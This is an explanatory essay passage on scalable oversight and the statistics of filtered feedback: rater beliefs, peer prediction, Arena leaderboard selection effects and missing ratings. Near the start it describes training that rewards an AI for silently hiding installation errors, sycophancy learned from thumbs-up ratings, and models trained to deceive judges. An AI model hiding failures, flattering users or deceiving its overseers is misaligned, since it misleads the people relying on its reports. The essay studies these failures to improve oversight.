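In the first situation, the best option is to try the installation and log any errors. But a visible failure is worth −4 in total, while a silent log looks worth −2, the average of 1 and −5. Standard training therefore favours hiding the errors, which is deceptive inflation.

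In the second situation, the AI should stop because the installation will probably fail. But the suspicious rater assumes the silent log means a failure was concealed, and gives stopping the lowest score of the three options. Training therefore favours an attempt that usually fails visibly, which is overjustification.

Telling raters to be more suspicious helps in the first situation, because honest logging looks best once they are more than 5/6 sure that silence means a hidden failure. It doesn't help in the second, because no level of suspicion makes standard training favour stopping when the installation has some chance of working but less than 1/3.

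These are deliberately small examples with a simulated rater. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't compute expected values over everything that might have happened, and the theorem doesn't establish how often human raters will be fooled. But people have made this kind of mistake. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

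### Correcting for what the rater believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the robot hand to explain a possible way to make such ratings informative again, which is to assign each rating to the behaviour the rater believed they saw. If the overseer knows that the rater believed the hand was grasping the ball, it can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, but not as evidence in favour of hovering in front of the ball.

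They also describe a rater who reviews code and misses a security vulnerability. If the rater never notices any vulnerabilities, the ratings don't show how much the rater minds them, and a reward model could fit the ratings perfectly while rewarding vulnerabilities. Adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the rater does notice fixes this. If the rater gives that code −3, and gives 2 to code that looks the same apart from the vulnerability, then the vulnerability lowers the score by 5 points. If the overseer knows that the second piece also has a vulnerability, which the rater missed, its score should be −3 too.

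So raters can miss some faults, as long as they catch each kind some of the time. A developer could arrange this by including some obvious cases in every batch.

The overseer also has to know what the rater noticed, which is difficult. Lang and colleagues tested a correction of this kind in four simulated settings, giving the training procedure the rater's exact beliefs. The procedure found the best policy in three settings, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the first CUDA situation above, the trained AI still hid the errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI was discarding error messages, so the procedure can't derive separate values for the two cases from the ratings.

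Nobody knows exactly what human raters believe. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that methods of this kind need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré hope to avoid this by having a capable AI model represent what happened, and a version of the same model represent what the rater thought happened. That version might be an earlier training checkpoint, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. They haven't tested the idea, and they call imitating the rater's beliefs its most speculative part.

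### What a thumbs-up reports

A chatbot user normally sees the whole answer but not the results of following it. This matters when developers train a model on users' ratings, as OpenAI partly did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

An honest thumbs-up can still be evidence that an answer was not candid, because it only shows that the user was pleased. If users give a thumbs-up to 80% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones, and the two kinds are equally common, then a thumbs-up lowers the chance that the answer was candid from 50% to 43%.

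It's hard to say how much of the GPT-4o problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from those of other changes in the same update. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. It called its explanation an early assessment.

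In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users later should help with advice that turns out badly, because by then they have seen the result. It won't help as much with users who still believe the flattery.

A better check is to measure the quality directly and see whether the ratings agree. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so its other tests could look good while the model became more sycophantic. It has since said it will add such tests and block a launch over concerns like those its expert testers raised, even when user ratings look good.

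### Known answers and repeated questions

An overseer can test raters by mixing in items whose correct answers it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends choosing items with highly certain answers and making them look like the ordinary ones. In its experiments with human preference data, these items revealed annotators' behavior better than instructed manipulation checks, which are survey questions that tell people which option to select.

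A short test can identify someone who clicks at random. Suppose the overseer hides 20 known-answer comparisons in a batch and requires at least 16 correct answers. A careful rater who gets 95% of them right will almost always pass, while someone who guesses every time has about a 0.6% chance of passing. But a rater who is careful half the time and guesses the other half will pass about 32% of the time.

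Raters who know about the test can also adjust to it. The *Golden Questions* paper models an annotator who earns a bonus for passing and chooses how much effort to make based on that. In ordinary statistics, the test's errors shrink exponentially as the number of checked items $n$ grows. With a strategic annotator, they shrink only at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so extra checks help much less.

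Known-answer items catch liars only if the liars can't recognise them. Someone who wants to promote one model can answer the obvious test questions correctly and lie about the rest. The items also can't cover questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

They can, however, reveal sincere mistakes if the overseer has seen more than the rater. In the CUDA example, a developer could collect 50 runs in which it knows the AI hid a failure and show raters only the logs. Even careful raters may approve some of these runs. If they approve 20, the false approval rate for this kind of failure is about 40%, which gives the developer an estimate of $\varepsilon$.

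Showing a rater the same item twice doesn't require a known answer, so it works for taste as well. Suppose a rater has a settled opinion about each pair but flips a coin on 20% of showings. The two choices will match 82% of the time:

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82.$$

The overseer can show a rater the same two answers twice to estimate how often the rater picks at random. Suppose the rater picks at random 20% of the time and otherwise picks the answer they prefer. Their two choices will then match 82% of the time, so an overseer who sees 82% agreement can work backwards to the 20%. The overseer should swap the order of the answers on the second showing, because otherwise a rater who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent.

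Some inconsistency is normal when two answers are close in quality. If a careful rater picks A 75% of the time, two independent choices will match only 62.5% of the time. A rater may also remember the first choice and repeat it. Asking twice won't reveal a rater who lies consistently, or a sincere one who misreads the log the same way both times.

### Paying raters to tell the truth

Developers can base annotators' pay on checks like these. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a developer that offers a contract and an annotator who then chooses how carefully to work, and studies how simple contracts based on monitoring results can raise quality. It points out that quality control differs from that in ordinary annotation because developers train on data from a mix of annotators and judge the finished model on dozens of measures. Presumably this also makes it hard to trace a weakness in the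 model to one person's ratings.

When nobody knows the correct answers, the obvious scheme is to pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this can reward lying. Suppose raters are checking code for a subtle bug and flag one piece in ten. The bug is hard to see, so when one rater flags a piece, a second rater flags it only 40% of the time. A rater who finds the bug has a 40% chance of agreeing with the second rater by reporting it and a 60% chance by keeping quiet.

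*Peer prediction* pays a rater for giving an answer that helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely a second participant's answer is, first without seeing the first participant's answer and then after seeing it. The first participant's score is

$$\log P(\text{second answer}\mid\text{first answer})-\log P(\text{second answer}).$$

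In the bug example, the expert initially estimates a 10% chance that the second rater will flag the code. If the first rater reports the bug, the estimate rises to 40%. The first rater then earns $\ln(0.4/0.1)=1.39$ if the second rater also flags it and $\ln(0.6/0.9)=-0.41$ if not, which averages to 0.31. If the first rater hides the bug, the estimate falls to about 7%. The second rater still has a 40% chance of finding the bug, so hiding it earns −0.14 on average. Reporting the bug is now the better choice, even though the second rater will probably disagree.

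Qiu and colleagues show that this works in general if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. If the others are honest, no participant can expect to gain by lying, and no other stable set of strategies gives anyone a higher reward. They also prove that this holds approximately when starting beliefs differ, provided the pool of participants and experts is large and varied.

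In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to give deceptive answers, then trained again on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model used for peer prediction had only 135 million parameters, yet the method did better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In tests on deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, direct judging did worse than guessing, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

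The expert's weakness seems to be part of the reason. It can't solve the problem alone, so it must rely on the first participant's answer, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. Stronger experts did worse in some tests. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between scores and correct answers with a 500-million-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge answers directly gave 0.24. An overseer with a capable judge may therefore do better to use it directly, at least when deception isn't the main worry.

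How closely the scores tracked accuracy also depended on the subject. Averaged over each subject area, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where training on the scores might make the model less accurate.

Peer prediction is also vulnerable to groups of deceptive participants. The proofs cover a participant who lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. The method worked better against deceptive majorities with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

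The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, so it can't correct a belief they share. If all the raters in the CUDA example see the same silent log and assume nothing went wrong, each one's approval will predict the others' very well. To find the mistake, the overseer needs a rater who has seen more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on part of the record with expensive ones based on all of it. If the developer randomly draws 100 runs that the other raters approved, and raters with the full record reject 15 of them, then about 15% of the approvals are wrong.

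## Check the pool from which the feedback was drawn

An overseer can know the filter exactly, receive only true reports and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the calculation also needs the base distribution. In the example with two answers and the message "at least one was rated good", each answer was good with probability 1/2. Suppose instead that 90% of the model's answers are good. Both answers are then good with probability 0.81, only the first with 0.09, only the second with 0.09, and neither with 0.01. Once the message arrives, the chance that both are good is

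$$\text{announce-if-true: } \frac{0.81}{0.81+0.09+0.09}=0.82 \qquad \text{random-pick: } \frac{0.81}{0.81+0.045+0.045}=0.90.$$

In general, if a share $p$ of answers is good, the announce-if-true filter gives $p/(2-p)$ and the random-pick filter gives $p$.

| Share of answers that are good | Announce-if-true | Random-pick | Bad-news-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
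| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 |

Mistaking a 10% pool for a 90% pool changes the answer by nearly 80 percentage points, while mistaking one of the first two filters for the other never changes it by more than about 17.

An overseer who receives many such messages can correct a bad guess about the pool. Under the announce-if-true filter, the good message arrives for 75% of pairs if half the answers are good, and for 99% of pairs if 90% are. A hundred pairs would be enough to tell which base rate is closer. But this is only the base rate among the answers people rated. The overseer usually wants to know about the answers users will get, and those may come from a different pool.

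### Rated prompts and real prompts

Suppose a model answers 90% of short coding questions well, but only 50% of questions about long documents. If 80% of the rated prompts are coding questions, 82% of the ratings will be good. If only 30% of real users' prompts are coding questions, 62% of the answers they get will be good. A rival that answers 75% of both kinds of question well would get fewer good ratings than this model, even though it would give real users more good answers.

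An overseer who knows both mixtures can reweight the ratings by topic, but reweighting can't help with kinds of prompts that nobody rated. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most work on long documents. Arena's users were also disproportionately developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

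The pool also changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats it had turned into battles between two models. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. A model's score can therefore change even when the model hasn't. Voters in these battles also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry model to account for both effects.

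Developers can also train for a particular pool. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three data mixtures, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the data coming from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. As the share of Arena data increased, the model's win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

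Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. That's fair, and MMLU doesn't resemble ordinary use either. But the experiment does show that training can greatly improve results on one pool without improving them on another.

Sometimes a model's behavior determines which cases enter the pool. Arena has a separate leaderboard for AI agents, and one of its measures was how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Suppose a careful model makes 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 1, while a careless model makes 20 and fixes 16. The careless model scores 80% against the careful model's 50%, although it leaves 4 mistakes unfixed rather than 1. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure so that it counts every turn that Arena can judge. Two weeks later, Arena fixed a similar fault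 in a measure of how quickly agents recovered from failed commands, which had ignored every session without a failure.

### A winning answer only beat the one beside it

The quality of the pool is harder to judge from comparisons than from ratings. Suppose a rater sees two of a model's answers and always picks a good one if there is one. If 10% of the model's answers are good, the chosen answer is good 19% of the time, and if 90% are good, this rises to 99%. In both cases the developer receives a list of pairs with one answer in each marked as the winner.

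The Bradley–Terry model can't recover the difference because it uses only the gaps between scores. The developer needs some ratings on an absolute scale to find out whether the winners are any good.

On a leaderboard, the "other answer" comes from a rival model, and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the rival's strength. A model that wins 75% of its battles against an opponent rated 1,000 gets a score of about 1,191, the same as a model that wins half its battles against an opponent rated 1,191. This works as long as the models meet under similar conditions and a chain of battles connects them all.

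Singh and colleagues simulated a change in conditions using four models with different strengths on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind but only 20% on the other. Over 2,000 battles, the prompts shifted from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, B rose in the final ranking and D fell, because B's early wins still counted and B no longer faced D as the prompts shifted to the tasks where D was stronger.

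If voters never compare models in one group with models in another, the votes can't determine how the groups rank against each other. Adding 100 points to every model in one group would leave the scores fitting the votes equally well. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Their simulation showed that missing comparisons can put models in the wrong order, but they didn't show that Arena's network had split into separate groups.

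Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It also reweights battles so that showing some models more often than others doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting can't make up for battles that never took place.

### The best of many scores

A developer can also make a model look better by testing many variants and publishing only the highest score. Suppose the developer tests $N$ equally good variants separately, and each score equals the same true score plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

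Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a single score is below $x$. The best score is below $x$ only if all $N$ scores are, which has probability $F(x)^N$. Singh and colleagues use this to derive the average gain from picking the best:

$$E[\text{best score}]-E[\text{one score}]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^N\right)dx.$$

Since $F(x)^N$ is smaller than $F(x)$ whenever $F(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the gain is positive for any $N$ of 2 or more. For normally distributed errors and ten variants, the integral is about $1.54\sigma$. The best score will almost always be too high, because it is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

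On a test with 500 questions, the score of a model that gets 70% right on average has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores would average about 73%. If all the variants answer the same questions, some of the random error is common to all their scores, and picking the best score inflates the result only through the error that differs between them.

For a leaderboard, $\sigma$ depends on the number of votes. After $n$ votes in battles against equally strong opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of $50/\sqrt n$ percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so $\sigma$ is roughly $347/\sqrt n$. This gives about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

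| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing the best | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56\sigma$ | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | $1.54\sigma$ | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | $2.00\sigma$ | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | $2.25\sigma$ | 25 | 14 |

Variants also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$. For ten variants, the best measured score is on average $1.54\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the group's mean, and a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 10 points, the lead is about 22 points, of which 11 are real and 11 are luck.

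### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that some companies gained an advantage on Arena in this way. Singh and colleagues combined records covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Those records did not include private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025. They asked the unnamed models "Who are you?" and assigned each one to the company given in its answer.

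Besides Meta's 27 private variants, Singh and colleagues attributed 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 of Meta's variants appeared only on the leaderboard for models that read images. Models can be wrong about who made them, and although one variant identified itself as Meta's 73 times, two of the 27 did so only once. Still, the overall pattern doesn't depend on a few doubtful cases. After testing its variants, Meta released one model, which Singh and colleagues say entered the leaderboard in second place.

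The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary of the findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text. These figures imply very different standard deviations in the scores, about 65 and 27 points respectively.

Arena's operators replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulated gain depended entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen, and that the simulation confused real differences between variants with random error. Their own simulation, with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, gave the gain of about 11 points mentioned earlier. The rough formula above gives 14, so their figure is plausible. Luck alone would produce a gain of 100 points from ten variants only if each had received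 about 29 votes.

Most of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants. Arena considers this acceptable because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. But the winner is the variant that Arena's voters liked best on Arena's prompts. If it won because it suits that pool, it will keep its lead in new votes from the same pool, but users elsewhere may not benefit.

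The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B to the real leaderboard. The model is made by Cohere, where several of them work. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no reason to think the copies differed. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company could still have published the 1,069. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Judging by the reported intervals, that gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

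The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy for a few preferred companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any provider submit as many variants as the system can handle. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought Arena's reply skipped the most interesting point. If a company can test dozens of models and release whichever scores highest, the rule doesn't prevent selection.

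In the Llama 4 case, voters had also rated a different version of the model from the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the downloadable version. More votes on the customised version would have made its score more precise without showing how good the downloadable one was.

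### What the rules are now

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena did neither. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains Arena's rules as of October 2026, sets no limit on private variants except what the system can handle. Arena treats a score as stable only after at least 1,000 votes, and a company can withdraw an unreleased variant before then. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it will publish the score whatever it is.

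Arena introduced the "preliminary" mark for previously tested models in September 2025. It doesn't say how many fresh votes it takes to remove the mark. It originally planned to require 2,000, but only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

How quickly new votes remove the luck depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and picks the highest-scoring one, which gains it 22 points on average. If Arena pools old and new votes, 1,000 new votes cut the gain to 11 points, and 3,000 cut it to about 5. Counting only the new votes would remove the gain at once. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though its changelog doesn't give a reason.

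The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A company can get an unreleased model onto the leaderboard if it makes the model available on Arena, publicly commits to a full release within two weeks, and confirms in writing that the Arena and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model.

### Dawid's selection paradox

An overseer who reasons as a Bayesian often shouldn't correct for selection, even though the best of ten scores is too high on average. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that once the data are in, the posterior (the updated probability distribution) is the same whether someone chose the case in advance or picked it for its high score.

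Suppose an overseer believes that the true scores of a developer's variants follow a normal distribution with mean $\theta=1{,}200$ and standard deviation $\tau=10$. Test scores add an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma=10$. One variant scores $x=1{,}222$. The best estimate of its true score is

$$\theta+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(x-\theta)=1{,}200+\tfrac12\times 22=1{,}211.$$

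Pulling a score towards the average like this is called *shrinkage*. The number of variants doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is 1,211 whether the developer tested one variant or picked the best of ten.

The reason is the same as for coarsening at random. The chance of the report is the chance that this variant scores 1,222, multiplied by the chance that the other nine score lower. The second factor doesn't depend on the winner's true score, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Shrinkage already corrects for the luck. With these numbers, the best of ten scores about 1,222 on average, and its true score averages about 1,211.

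Senn checked this in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008) with a simulation of drug tests. The errors had four times the variance of the drugs' true effects, so the estimate of a drug's true effect should be one fifth of its measured effect. In 500 runs Senn picked one of ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measured effect. The slope relating true to measured effects was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest.

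The paradox depends on the overseer knowing $\theta$ and $\tau$. Senn explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* that having such a prior is like having already seen the true values of thousands of variants, so nine more noisy scores add nothing. Few overseers know so much about a new family of models, and a wrong guess matters more when someone has picked the case for its score. For a variant that scored 1,222, the estimate is 1,204 if $\tau$ is 5 and 1,220 if $\tau$ is 30. For a variant that scored 1,202, the two estimates differ by less than 2 points. Senn also passes on Dawid's warning that a convenient choice of prior can produce results "you simply should not believe".

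The formula also fails if the "variants" are one model tested ten times, because the other nine scores are then also evidence about that model's true score. The chance that all nine fall below 1,222 is higher if the true score is low, so this chance no longer cancels out of the calculation. With the same prior and error as before, the estimate falls from 1,211 to about 1,205.

Most families of variants fall somewhere between these extremes. Senn models this with a prior in two stages, using drugs from one chemical class. Each class has an average effect, and each drug's effect varies around its class average. The total variance of the true effects is 1. A share $\gamma^2$ of it lies within classes, and the rest lies between them. In Senn's example, the error variance is 1/2, one drug has a measured effect of 3, and the other drugs tested from its class average 1. Ignoring the class gives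 an estimate of 2. Senn's formula gives these estimates:

| Share of variance within the class ($\gamma^2$) | 2 drugs tested | 5 drugs tested | 100 drugs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all drugs in the class are equal) | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 2.25 |

The number of drugs and their average result now matter, and they can raise or lower the estimate. If the drugs in a class are all alike, a hundred modest results show that the one high result was mostly luck, which lowers the estimate. If the drugs differ a lot, the same results mainly show that the class is better than expected, which raises the estimate.

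An overseer who has all the scores still doesn't need to correct the winner's score for being the highest. Senn's formula uses only that score, the average of the others and the number tested. But a developer that publishes only its best score withholds the average and the number tested. In Senn's simulation of this case, the winners' true effects no longer followed the same line as those of drugs picked at random.

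The missing scores would also help the overseer choose a prior. Suppose a developer publishes all ten scores, the highest is 1,222, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$. If the scores have a standard deviation of 14, about half their variance comes from real differences, and the overseer should expect about half of the winner's lead over the group average to be real. If their standard deviation is only 10, error alone could explain all the variation, and the best guess for the winner is close to the average of the ten. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the overseer can't estimate it at all from the highest score alone.

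## Estimate the filter from the ratings and the silences

Suppose users have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot in a week. They give 160 of them a thumbs up and 200 a thumbs down, and leave the other 9,640 unrated. The developer wants to know what share of users were satisfied. The naive score, 160 out of 360, is 44%.

The true share of satisfied users could be 80%, with 2% of 8,000 satisfied users leaving the 160 thumbs up and 10% of 2,000 dissatisfied users leaving the 200 thumbs down. The naive score could also be right, if both groups responded at the same 3.6% rate. If satisfied users were more likely to rate, the true share could be 20%.

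| Satisfied users | Their response rate | Dissatisfied users | Their response rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 10% | 160 | 200 |
| 4,444 | 3.6% | 5,556 | 3.6% | 160 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 8% | 8,000 | 2.5% | 160 | 200 |

As in the earlier example with 83 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down, more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. The share of satisfied users isn't identifiable from volunteered ratings alone, so the overseer needs an assumption or another kind of data.

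### The response ratio

Let $q$ be the share of satisfied users among $N$ conversations, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. If ratings are honest, every thumbs up comes from a satisfied user and every thumbs down from a dissatisfied one. The expected numbers of thumbs up ($U$) and thumbs down ($D$) are then

$$U=N\,q\,r_+ \qquad\qquad D=N\,(1-q)\,r_-.$$

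Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{U}{D}\times\kappa, \qquad \text{where } \kappa=\frac{r_-}{r_+}.$$

The *response ratio* κ is how many times more likely a dissatisfied user is than a satisfied one to leave a rating. In the example, $U/D$ is 0.8, so the odds that a user was satisfied are 0.8κ.

| κ | Odds of satisfaction | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |
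| 1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 89% |

Uncertainty about κ matters much more here than the small number of ratings. If the overseer knows that κ is 5, chance variation in the counts gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 83%. If κ is actually 2, the estimate drops to 62%.

The number of conversations cancelled out of the rule, so the silences don't help choose a value of κ. They only limit the response rates, which can't exceed 100%. Any share from 1.6% to 98% is still possible, although further assumptions can narrow that range.

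An overseer can compare two versions of a model without knowing κ, as long as κ stays the same. Suppose a new version gets 240 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down. The ratio of ups to downs has doubled from 0.8 to 1.6, so the odds of satisfaction have doubled. If κ is 1, the share of satisfied users rose from 44% to 62%, and if κ is 5, it rose from 80% to 89%. But if the developer moved the thumbs-down button into a menu and that halved the number of thumbs down, the ratio would double with no change in the model.

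### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether an analyst can ignore the silent users depends on why they are silent. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) explains the usual classification of missing data using the example of a school that wants to know how many of its students are obese. The school has every student's age and gender, but some students don't report their weight.

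- If students lose their questionnaires by accident, the answers are *missing completely at random*. The chance that an answer is missing is unrelated to age, gender or weight.
- If rebellious teenagers refuse to answer, the chance depends on age, which the school knows. The answers are *missing at random* as long as obese students are as likely to answer as other students of the same age.
- If obese students are embarrassed and keep their weight to themselves, the answers are *missing not at random*.

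For ratings, let $Y$ be whether the user was satisfied, $R$ whether they left a rating, and $X$ everything the overseer can see about every conversation, such as its topic and language. Ratings are missing at random if

$$P(R \mid Y, X)=P(R \mid X).$$

This means κ is 1 among conversations that look alike to the overseer. It is coarsening at random, applied to values that the overseer sees either exactly or not at all. The name is misleading, because the condition can hold even when programmers are ten times as likely to rate as other users.

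Mohan and Pearl prove that if satisfaction affects who responds, and the overseer knows nothing else about how the two are related, no method can recover the true share. In their example, the very rich and the very poor won't state their income in a survey, so even infinitely many replies wouldn't reveal how income is distributed.

As with coarsening at random, the observed ratings can't show whether the condition holds. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) points out that checking a model of the missing ratings would require having those ratings.

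### Weighting the ratings that arrive

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each rating as $1/p$ conversations, where $p$ is the chance that a conversation of that kind yields a visible rating. If satisfied users rate 2% of the time, each thumbs up stands for 50 conversations, and if dissatisfied users rate 10% of the time, each thumbs down stands for 10. The 160 thumbs up then represent 8,000 conversations and the 200 thumbs down represent 2,000, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 80%.

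This works even when ratings are missing not at random, but only if the overseer has the right values of $p$. Analysts usually estimate them from the share of conversations with a rating in each group they can observe, such as a topic. Suppose the 10,000 conversations divide like this:

| Topic | Conversations | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share rated | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2,000 | 72 | 168 | 12% | 30% |
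| Everything else | 8,000 | 88 | 32 | 1.5% | 73% |

Each coding rating counts as $1/0.12$ conversations, or about 8, and each other rating as $1/0.015$, or about 67. The thumbs up then represent about 6,470 satisfied users, or 65%.

*Reweighting by topic* gives the same answer more directly. The overseer takes the share of positive ratings in each topic and averages them according to how many conversations each topic had:

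$$0.2\times 30\%+0.8\times 73.3\%=64.7\%.$$

Reweighting by topic corrects for coding users supplying two thirds of the ratings but only a fifth of the conversations. Both calculations assume that ratings are missing at random within each topic. If dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to rate in both topics, the κ rule gives 52% satisfied for coding and 87% for everything else, or 80% overall. Reweighting alone would then have removed only part of the bias.

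In that case κ is 2.5 within each topic but about 5 across all conversations, because dissatisfied users are concentrated in the topic where everyone rates more often. An overseer who borrows a value of κ from another product needs to know whether it is a within-topic or an overall figure, because the overall figure will change if the mix of topics changes, even if users behave the same way.

Weighting also requires that every kind of conversation has some chance of yielding a rating. An app that accepts only complaints collects no ratings from satisfied users, so no weighting can account for them. A very small chance makes the estimate less reliable. In the table, 120 ratings represent 80% of the conversations, so a few unusual users could shift the result noticeably.

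### Learning from what silent users do

Users who don't click thumbs up or down often leave other traces. Nam and colleagues, for example, used a classifier to look for annoyance in programmers' next messages. An overseer can sometimes infer κ from a trace that exists for every conversation.

Mohan and Pearl show how to estimate the filter using the example of a survey in which people's income affects whether they state it, but the analyst knows whether each person has enough relevant work experience. The method requires that experience be related to income, and that people with the same income be equally likely to state it, whatever their experience.

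Applied to ratings, the trace could be whether the user asked the same question again. Suppose 10% of users who gave a thumbs up did so, compared with 60% of those who gave a thumbs down. Across all 10,000 conversations, the figure is 20%. If silent users with the same level of satisfaction behave like those who rated, then

$$0.20=0.10\,q+0.60\,(1-q),$$

so $q$ is 80% and κ is 5. If the naive score of 44% had been right, about 38% of all users would have asked again.

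The weak point is the assumption that equally satisfied raters and silent users behave alike. The angriest users may be more likely both to click thumbs-down and to ask again. If only 40% of the *silent* dissatisfied users repeat their question, the same data imply that 68% of users were satisfied, 12 points lower than the calculation above. A trace is also of little use if it hardly differs between satisfied and dissatisfied users, because small errors in the percentages then cause large errors in the estimate.

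### Supplying the response ratio from experience

Morandi and Viswanathan instead put rough knowledge of users' habits into a Bayesian model. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. They took 20,000 of the answers and counted a score of 7 out of 10 or more as good. An algorithm sorted the prompts into 18 topics and left out nearly half because they fitted none. True quality, the share of answers counted as good, was 62.5%.

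They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. In each topic, satisfied users had a response rate between 2% and 12%, and κ was between 1 and 10. The simulated users were always honest.

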